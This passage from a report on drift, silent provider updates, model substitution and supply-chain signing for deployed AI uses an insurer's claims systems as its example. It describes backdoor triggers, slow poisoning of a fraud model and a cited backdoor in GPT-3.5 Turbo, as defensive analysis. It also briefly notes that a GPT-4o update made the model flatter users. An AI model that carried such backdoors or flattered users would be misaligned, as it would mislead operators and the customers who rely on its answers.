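The size of the fall depends on the data. Results differed greatly from year to year, and on an older collection of apps, the same method's F1 fell only from 86 to 68 over a few years. Nor would any security company leave a detector unchanged for a decade. But detectors decayed with more than one way of describing an app. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) described 858,859 apps by their code and permissions, by their behaviour when run, and by the structure of the program, and detectors based on each description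 got much worse with time. Combining the descriptions raised LightGBM's F1 on the most distant years from 36 to 48, which is still poor.

In hospitals, a change in how staff work may cause drift. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to train a model that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. At one hospital, the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests changed. The researchers measured the model's performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the change in BNP testing, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. For patients with respiratory diseases, it fell by 0.12 after either change.

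The researchers found no shift in the data after two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one. They also found no shift across the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole, but they did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. An operator that compares only whole years could therefore miss a shift that lasts a month. The study simulated the model's use on past records, so the model did not affect any patient's treatment.

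### Language models in use

Recent evidence is mixed on whether large language models, which learn from a great deal of text, cope with change better than a small fraud model. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested models on questions sorted by date. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on questions about recent news articles than on questions about older ones. When predicting which papers a scientific article cites, they did worse on recent articles. These results do not prove that the models decay in use, because the questions from some years may be harder.

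For an operator, the more useful finding is that old test results predict a model's performance less well than recent ones. Thomas and colleagues tried to predict how 19 open models would score on the next year's questions in 12 datasets. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average of all earlier years, reduced the typical error by about a third. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, predicting the next month's score from a twelve-month-old result gave more than twice the error of predicting it from the previous month's result. A test that the insurer ran last winter is therefore weaker evidence about next month's performance than one it ran last week, even if the model has not changed.

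People also change how they use a model. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real messages sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned 81 smaller models on messages from one period, place or group of users, and tested them on messages from another. Each test included a second model trained on the same kind of messages as those in the test. A language model judged both models' answers and, on average, rated the second model's answers better in 73% of comparisons.

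That figure doesn't mean that quality fell by 73%, because a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin, and the study doesn't show how many of the losing answers were bad. In one example, a model trained on the first few months lost 53% of its comparisons on messages from several months later, tied 15% and won about 30%. The gap between groups of users was larger, with an average loss rate of 88%. For the insurer, offering the assistant to a new group of customers may be a bigger change than letting a few months pass.

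The assistant also has no simple error rate, because a question about a roof has many acceptable answers. Staff have to decide what to measure, and drift may show up in something they left out. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% through five rounds of checks while the variety of its answers fell to less than a sixth of what it had been. Bajaj also reviewed 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems, from many causes besides drift, and classed 53% as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them.

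### Does gradual change mean drift and abrupt change an attack?

An operator that sees performance fall needs to know whether to call the data scientists or the security team. The NSA and its partners offer a rule in their May 2025 guidance. Drift is more likely if the changes are gradual, while an attempt to compromise the model is more likely if they are abrupt and dramatic. They reason that attackers often want a large effect quickly. Four hard cases test the rule.

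| Case | Change in average performance | What the rule points to | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | None that anyone could see | Nothing | Attack |
| Slow poisoning | Gradual | Drift | Attack |
| Miles become kilometres | Abrupt | Attack | Change in a data feed |
| Provider's update | Abrupt | Attack | The provider's decision |

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one message in a million and the model fails on every such message, the error rate rises by 0.0001 percentage points. That is less than a thousandth of the 0.14-point standard deviation in the DDM example, so no one could detect a change, fast or slow, to apply the rule to.

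Slow poisoning is an attack that looks like drift. Suppose an attacker submits a few more invented theft claims each month so that the fraud model will come to treat them as normal. Theft's share of all claims rises by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 35%, while the share of storm claims falls from 50% to 35%. The population stability index never reaches 0.001 if the insurer compares each month with the one before, but it climbs to 0.137 after 15 months if the insurer compares each month with the original one. A fixed reference period therefore makes the change much easier to see, although 0.137 is still below the usual threshold of 0.2 and the index would not show who was responsible.

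The agencies give a change from miles to kilometres as an example of drift. Suppose the insurer's fraud model uses the distance from a customer's home to the repair firm, and the company that supplies the distances switches units one night. The model now receives 16 instead of 10 for a firm 10 miles away, and by morning it has flagged thousands of ordinary repairs as suspicious. Nobody has attacked the system, and only the units have changed. The best remedy is to convert the distances back to miles. Retraining the model would be slower and would create a new problem if the supplier reversed the switch.

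The agencies' other two examples fit the rule no better. One is a merger between two organisations, which usually takes effect on a particular date. The other is a new type of malware that a detector has never seen. An attacker causes this drift by changing the malware, without touching the detector, its data or its supply chain.

A provider's update to a hosted model is also abrupt, and the provider may not announce it. Bajaj classes these silent updates as "model drift", but the operator needs to contact the provider about them rather than the data scientists or the security team.

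These cases are deliberately difficult, so they do not show how often the rule would be right. That depends on how common abrupt attacks are compared with abrupt accidents. Suppose a system has 100 harmless changes in a year, 10 of them abrupt, and one attack, also abrupt. Only one of the 11 abrupt changes is then an attack, even though most of the harmless changes were not abrupt. These figures are invented, but an organisation that installs new software every week probably has many more accidents than attacks.

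The speed of a change is still a good guide to urgency, since an abrupt fall can do a lot of harm in a day. To find the cause, the insurer should look at what changed at the time, such as a software release, a data feed, a supplier's notice, or a burst of claims from a few new accounts. It should not close the security investigation just because the decline was slow.

### Retraining on live data

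The agencies advise operators to update their models regularly with current data, which can work very well for concept drift. In one of Oda's artificial streams, where the rule linking inputs to answers changed, a model that was never retrained averaged 60% accuracy and one that was retrained after each alarm averaged 86%. Where only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Subasri and colleagues found that updating their hospital model whenever they detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic.

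Updating a model may only delay its decay. *MARD* (2026) reports results for a malware detector that asks experts to label selected new apps and learns from the labels. Its F1 stayed at about 90% from 2017 to 2019, then fell to 71% in 2021. *MARD* proposes a rival method, so its tests may understate the older detector's performance.

Retraining can also damage a model, which may lose old skills as it learns new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Vela and colleagues describe the choice as one between two evils, since an operator can either skip retraining and accept the decay, or retrain and take responsibility for whatever goes wrong. Timing is also a problem. If the insurer retrains on last week's claims, it does not yet know which were fraudulent, but if it waits 120 days to find out, the new model will be four months out of date when it is first used.

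Live data creates a security problem because it comes from the public. If an insurer pays a false claim and never questions it, the claim enters the next training set as an example of an honest one, and the next model is a little more likely to approve similar claims. This can happen without any plan to poison the model, and a fraudster who does plan to poison it needs no access to the insurer's computers.

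The number of false claims a deliberate attack would need is hard to estimate. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they chose both the question and the answer in each example. A claimant writes only the claim, which doesn't count as honest until the insurer pays it. Systems that learn directly from users' ratings are more exposed because the attacker also supplies the rating.

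The insurer does not retrain its hosted language model, but it faces the same choice when it updates the document store. After the court ruling about hail, the insurer could correct the assistant the same day by adding a page of guidance, without changing the weights. But if the insurer let the assistant add pages by itself from conversations with customers, a customer could write the guidance.

The NSA and its partners say that operators should retest a model each time new data or user feedback goes into it, and should protect that data as carefully as the original training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison with historical data is invalid if an attacker has poisoned the historical data too. That is a reason to keep a fixed set of test claims that nothing from the live system can alter. But Thomas and colleagues' results show that old tests gradually lose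 their value, and a set chosen before home batteries were common would not reveal that the assistant handles them badly.

The insurer therefore needs both a fixed test set and a recent one, which should contain claims that staff have picked at random and checked. If a retrained model does well on recent claims and badly on the fixed set, it may have forgotten something, or the right answers to some old cases may have changed. If it does well on both, it could still have learned a poisoned rule that affects only a kind of claim neither set contains. Two hundred inspected roofs are enough to catch a large error, but far too few to replace the thousands of unchecked claims the model learns from.

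## Changes made by the model's provider

The provider of the hosted language model that answers the insurer's customers decides when to change it, and the insurer may be able to detect a change only from the model's answers. When the insurer retrains its own fraud model, by contrast, its staff know the date and can compare the old version with the new one.

### GPT-4 and the prime-number test

The best-known study of this problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on eight kinds of task. In one of them, the model had to say whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what random guessing would achieve. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

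The researchers had told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and about 4 in June, so the newer version was giving only a final answer without the steps. The instruction had raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but made almost no difference in June.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which of those abilities the model displays. The first version of the study tested only primes, on which GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. When Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers, the March version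 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version really looked for divisors and that only the default guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added composites to their test, and the March version got about 70% of them right. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the two groups had chosen different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than four-fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Someone who tried only these three divisors, and otherwise answered "prime", would score about 91% on the revised test. GPT-4's score of 84% in March and its fall to 51% are therefore poor evidence that it could test for primes and then lost the ability.

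The change in behaviour is real, however, and it can break software built on the model. On a programming task, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the June version had started to add other text around the code. A person would ignore the extra text, but a program that runs the answer directly would fail. The insurer's software could fail in the same way if the model began to put a friendly sentence before the claim amount. Some changes were improvements. GPT-4's score on questions that require several facts rose from 1% to 38%.

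Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered as different versions. Their results show how much two versions can differ, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a model while keeping its name the same. Detecting such a change requires repeatedly sending the same request to the same model name.

### Log-probability tracking

Repeating a full set of test questions soon becomes expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method needs only one word of input and one word of output.

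Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the natural logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. A probability of 50% has a logarithm of −0.69, and one of 5% has −3.00. These numbers can change while the visible answer stays the same, so they reveal smaller changes to the model than the text does. The method has four steps.

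1. Send the letter "x" and request a single token of output with its log-probabilities. Do this N times now and N times later.
2. For each token, average the log-probability over the N earlier responses (a) and over the N later ones (b). If a response leaves out a token that others include, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
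4. Mix all 2N responses together, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the real one.

The last step, a permutation test, is needed because the numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything. A provider processes many customers' requests together and on different machines, which slightly alters the arithmetic. The random splits show how large S gets from this noise alone.

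Suppose the average log-probabilities of three tokens were −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 last week and are −0.7, −1.1 and −3.3 today. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.004, and noise is an unlikely explanation.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models further, deleting weights, or adding random noise to the weights. AUROC here measures how well each method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones.

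| Method | What the operator sends | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of texts | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on one round of requests an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The uncertainty ranges of the two best AUROC figures overlap, so the new method's clearest advantage over the algebra test is that it was cheaper. The new method was also much better at detecting very small changes, such as a single step of fine-tuning, but all three methods were weak at detecting small LoRA adapters.

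### Suspected changes at ten providers

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one model. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

Testing every hour at the usual 5% threshold would produce more than 400 false alarms a year per endpoint, so the researchers used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so the count probably leaves out many smaller changes.

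Most of the changes were at endpoints serving open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. They also changed more often. The seven companies that served only open-weight models averaged about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. The lower rate is based on only three changes, and the study found none at OpenAI.

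An operator gets the full stability of an open-weight model only by running its own copy. Anyone can download the weights and check their hash, but a company that hosts the model also chooses the software, the hardware and how precisely to store each weight. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests that the company had replaced only the tokenizer.

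No provider confirmed a change, although Chauvin and colleagues asked several about earlier suspected cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, but Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

An alarm shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters to the insurer, whose customers send messages unlike the test's single letter "x". Because the test is cheap, it is best used to decide when to run the expensive ones. It would also miss a change that affects only later words, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. A provider that recognised the test could return old numbers for it, though if anyone found out, this would look worse than an unannounced update.

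The most serious limit is access. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities.

### Services that hide log-probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a change-detection test that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the answer.

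The temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The tester sets it to zero, so the model always picks the most likely token. A slight change to the weights then does not change the answer to an ordinary prompt. With a tied prompt, two tokens tie for most likely, and noise in the arithmetic makes the answer alternate between them. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The researchers proved that as the temperature approaches zero, tied prompts become ever more sensitive to small changes in the weights, and ordinary prompts become useless for detecting them.

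To find tied prompts, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps any that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one tied prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They recorded 50 answers to each tied prompt as a reference, and later compared three new answers to each of five prompts against it. With an even tie, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would be unreliable. The probability that they agree on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

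In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting version 0.3 by name but received the other model's answers.

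### Sellers that substitute another model

Neither of these monitors would catch a seller that served the wrong model from the start, because they compare a service only with its own past. A substitution audit compares the service with the model the seller advertises.

The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 where the official service is expensive or unavailable. These services don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 17 of them in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of questions to a model and finds the known model whose answers are closest.

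At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the model they advertised, so errors at that rate would explain fewer than one of the 11. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But at four of the 11, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A wish to save money can't explain those four, and the tool may have confused closely related models.

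Passing the identity test did not guarantee good answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of US medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through each reseller, yet LLMmap identified the model correctly at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Conversely, one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" failed the identity test and resembled the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. That model scores 11 percentage points lower than the real GPT-4o-mini on competition mathematics but within two points of it on a difficult science test, so a customer who had checked only the science scores would not have noticed a pronounced difference.

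A compressed copy of the right model is harder to detect than a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several common tests on this kind of substitution.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% correct, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It names its family at best, and a system prompt can make it give a false name |
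| Compare benchmark scores | Nearly equal: 78.2% for the original Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for a compressed copy on one test |
| Compare answers word for word at temperature zero | Honest services also failed to match a local copy exactly |
| Compare large samples of text statistically | No better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy |

The last row describes a seller that sends most requests to the real model and a few to the cheap one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is better at detecting such mixtures. The tester sends each prompt to the service once and to a trusted copy of the model many times, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers by how likely the copy is to write each one. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so if the service's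 answers rank near one end too often, the models differ. The prompts can be ordinary customer questions, so the seller cannot easily recognise the test and send those requests to the real model. But the test needs a copy of the weights, so it works only for open-weight models.

Audits can also wrongly indicate that an honest company has substituted a model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a provider's own system prompt can change a model's text enough for such tests to misidentify the model. Its method instead compares which tool the model chooses in a given situation, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect this choice. The method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested, but that figure does not measure false positives.

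*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both difficulties by testing for a few answers that are very untypical of the advertised model. A seller that substitutes another model for a few requests produces such answers, whereas an honest provider's settings tend to make all its answers a little more or less typical. For resellers that fail a test, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates which model they used and for what share of requests.

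The insurer buys its model directly from the developer, so it has less reason to worry about being given a substitute. It also has less to compare the model with, because the developer's service is the only genuine source of a closed model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a determined seller, and favour hardware that can prove which model it is running.

### Faults in the software that serves a model

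A model can behave differently even when its provider does not change its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, on 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
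| A wrong setting made unsuitable tokens likely | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | The most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration |

The compiler bug had existed for months. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it happened to hide the bug. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

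Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. The company says its tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also varied between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison called one part of the episode notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

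A customer's own tests would probably have missed the routing fault in its first weeks. If the insurer had run 500 test claims while 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, about four would have gone there, and some of those would still have received a good answer. A monitor that sent one request an hour would have had about a 17% chance of reaching a wrong server on a given day. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a few customers could have had a bad conversation from start to finish while the average looked normal.

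The effect also depended on where a customer bought the model. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two insurers using the same snapshot that month could have had quite different results without Anthropic breaking its promise about snapshots. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

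### Changes to Claude Code and Grok

Operators that rent the harness as well as the model are exposed to more changes. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness. Customers who used the same models through the API were not affected.

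On 4 March the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. It announced the change inside the product, but most users kept the new default. After complaints, the company restored the old default on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change intended to make old sessions cheaper to resume. It was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

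On 16 April, the provider added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance, and the provider reversed the change on 20 April.

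A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model's true success rate stays at 80%, two runs of 500 separate tasks will still differ by three percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. The deletion bug escaped the tests because it appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. It passed several human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Many staff were also using a different build of the program from the one customers had. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model and to release risky changes gradually.

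InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users wanted to be notified whenever the system prompt changes, because published test scores may be based on an older prompt. It also describes an outside analysis of 6,852 saved sessions by Stella Laurenzo, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of that analysis, but the symptoms match. A customer with detailed records of its own sessions can therefore find a change that the provider's tests missed.

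A system prompt can also change against the provider's wishes. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If that explanation is right, the two blamed on employees were compromises and the other was an authorised change that went wrong. A business that relied on Grok could not have told from its answers alone which kind of incident had occurred.

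A provider's deliberate changes to the weights can also go wrong. In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### The US appeals ruling on Anthropic

A customer may see a provider's power over a model as a danger even if the provider has never misused that power. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted an argument of this kind on 25 September 2026. It voted two to one to uphold the decision by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain.

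Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk.

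The department objected to the refusal itself and to the company's power to change Claude's weights and guardrails. It also cited an episode in which one of the company's executives had queried how a contractor used the model in a military operation. An official wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

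The case depended on a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judges Katsas and Rao held that this requires no bad motive, because the law looks at the company's conduct and not at its reasons. Anthropic denied having a back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

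The majority is right about the technical point. A customer could prevent later changes by keeping a frozen copy of a model, but the copy would gradually become outdated and would still have whatever behaviour its developer had trained into it. The same is true for every company that trains the models it sells, so this point alone cannot show that Anthropic is a greater risk than its competitors. Anthropic differed from them by refusing the contract term, and the majority gave that refusal as the reason for the exclusion when it rejected the company's free-speech claim.

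The strongest point in the department's favor is that the military cannot easily replace a model in the middle of an operation if it loses confidence in the supplier. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the company were reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority also held that Hegseth could cut ties with the company completely without reviewing every contractor's every use of Claude.

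Judge Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that the word covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading would limit the law to acts close to a supply-chain compromise, while the majority's also covers restrictions and changes that a provider announces in advance.

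The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different result on 27 August, when it set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with that decision under the narrower law, but that the decision did not control the case before it.

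Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the exclusion remained in force.

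## What signatures, inventories and logs can prove

A customer that doubts a supplier can ask for evidence. Suppliers and operators keep several kinds of records about a component, each of which helps answer a different question.

| Question about a component | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is it unchanged? | Cryptographic hash |
| Who released it? | Digital signature, public transparency log |
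| How did the supplier make it? | Build attestation, AI bill of materials |
| Does it behave well? | None of these |

Suppose the insurer downloads the claims model that recommends payment whenever a message mentions a copper weathervane. The hash matches, the signature belongs to the real publisher, and the publisher has truthfully listed every dataset, but the model still recommends paying false claims that mention one.

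### Is the component unchanged?

The insurer can hash its copy of the file and compare the result with the expected hash. This works only if the expected hash comes from a reliable source, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the hash beside it. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models locally, therefore distinguishes comparing hashes from "authenticated provenance", which also establishes who supplied the file or the list of hashes.

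A model usually comes as a folder of files, and an attacker may need to change only one of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification that covers the whole folder, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The publisher's software calculates a hash for each file and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, without changing the model. The user's software checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

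The manifest can include the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights, so it would expose a tokenizer table that an attacker altered after the publisher signed.

### Who released it?

Anyone can sign a file, including an attacker, so the user also needs to know whose key made the signature. The OpenSSF specification accepts company certificates, bare keys and certificates that publishers issue to themselves. With a self-issued certificate, the user has to confirm the owner through another source. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the company's certificate from the same online catalogue as the model. Someone who controlled the catalogue could replace both, although a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

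Publishers can avoid managing keys by using Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps.

1. The developer, or the automatic process that trains the model, logs in through an identity service.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The publisher's software signs the manifest.
4. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
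5. The user's software checks the signature, the log entry and whether the identity is the one the user expected.

This leaves no long-lived secret to steal, such as the PyPI token in the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account or training process can still obtain a valid certificate. A rogue insider could release models as if the company had signed them. Doing so would leave a public entry in the log, but the company would have to be watching it to notice. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents such releases is therefore slightly too strong.

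NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the model-signing specification.

The best broad count of signing comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which examined 2.02 million commits (saved changes to model folders) made on Hugging Face in 2023. Only about 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face marked 296 of those as valid. On Maven Central, a registry of Java packages that requires signatures, publishers signed 97.1% of files, but only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. Most of the rest failed because public keys were missing, expired or faulty. The Hugging Face figure predates the OpenSSF specification and concerns a different way of signing, so it does not show how many publishers sign models now. But the contrast with Maven Central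 suggests that few publishers sign unless a registry requires it.

A signature also achieves nothing if nobody checks it, and the recurring loading patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found included no such check.

### How did the supplier make it?

For ordinary software, a build attestation, which is a signed statement from the system that built the package, can answer this question. The in-toto framework defines a signed record for each step, with the hashes of its input and output files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds levels of assurance, which depend partly on how well the build system resists tampering.

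An attestation for the insurer's gateway library might state that a named build service made a package with a specific hash from a specific version of the source code. If LiteLLM had always published attestations and installers had required them, the installers would have rejected the malicious releases of March 2026, because the attackers apparently uploaded those directly to PyPI. The same rule would not have stopped the malicious release of October 2026, because LiteLLM's official pipeline signed it.

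Users can sometimes check an attestation by repeating the build. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that more than 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian, a free operating system, are identical when rebuilt. For those packages, a different hash is a reason to suspect tampering.

Training a model rarely works this way. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a large sum into many parts, which may finish in a different order each time. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that such differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights even without tampering.

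Suppose a supplier attests that it trained the claims model on a particular dataset with a particular program. The insurer obtains both, repeats the training at great expense and gets a different hash. The hashes would differ whether the supplier was honest or an attacker had secretly added poisoned examples, so the insurer still has to trust whoever signed the attestation. An attacker who controls the training computers can therefore get a valid attestation for a poisoned model.

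PyTorch has a setting that makes operations repeatable on the same hardware and software, though they usually run more slowly. But the insurer would need an identical set of machines, which it could not afford for a large language model.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose separate checks for the repeatable steps, such as preparing the data and compressing the finished model. The insurer would then have to rely on an attestation only for the training itself.

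### Can anyone check a compressed model?

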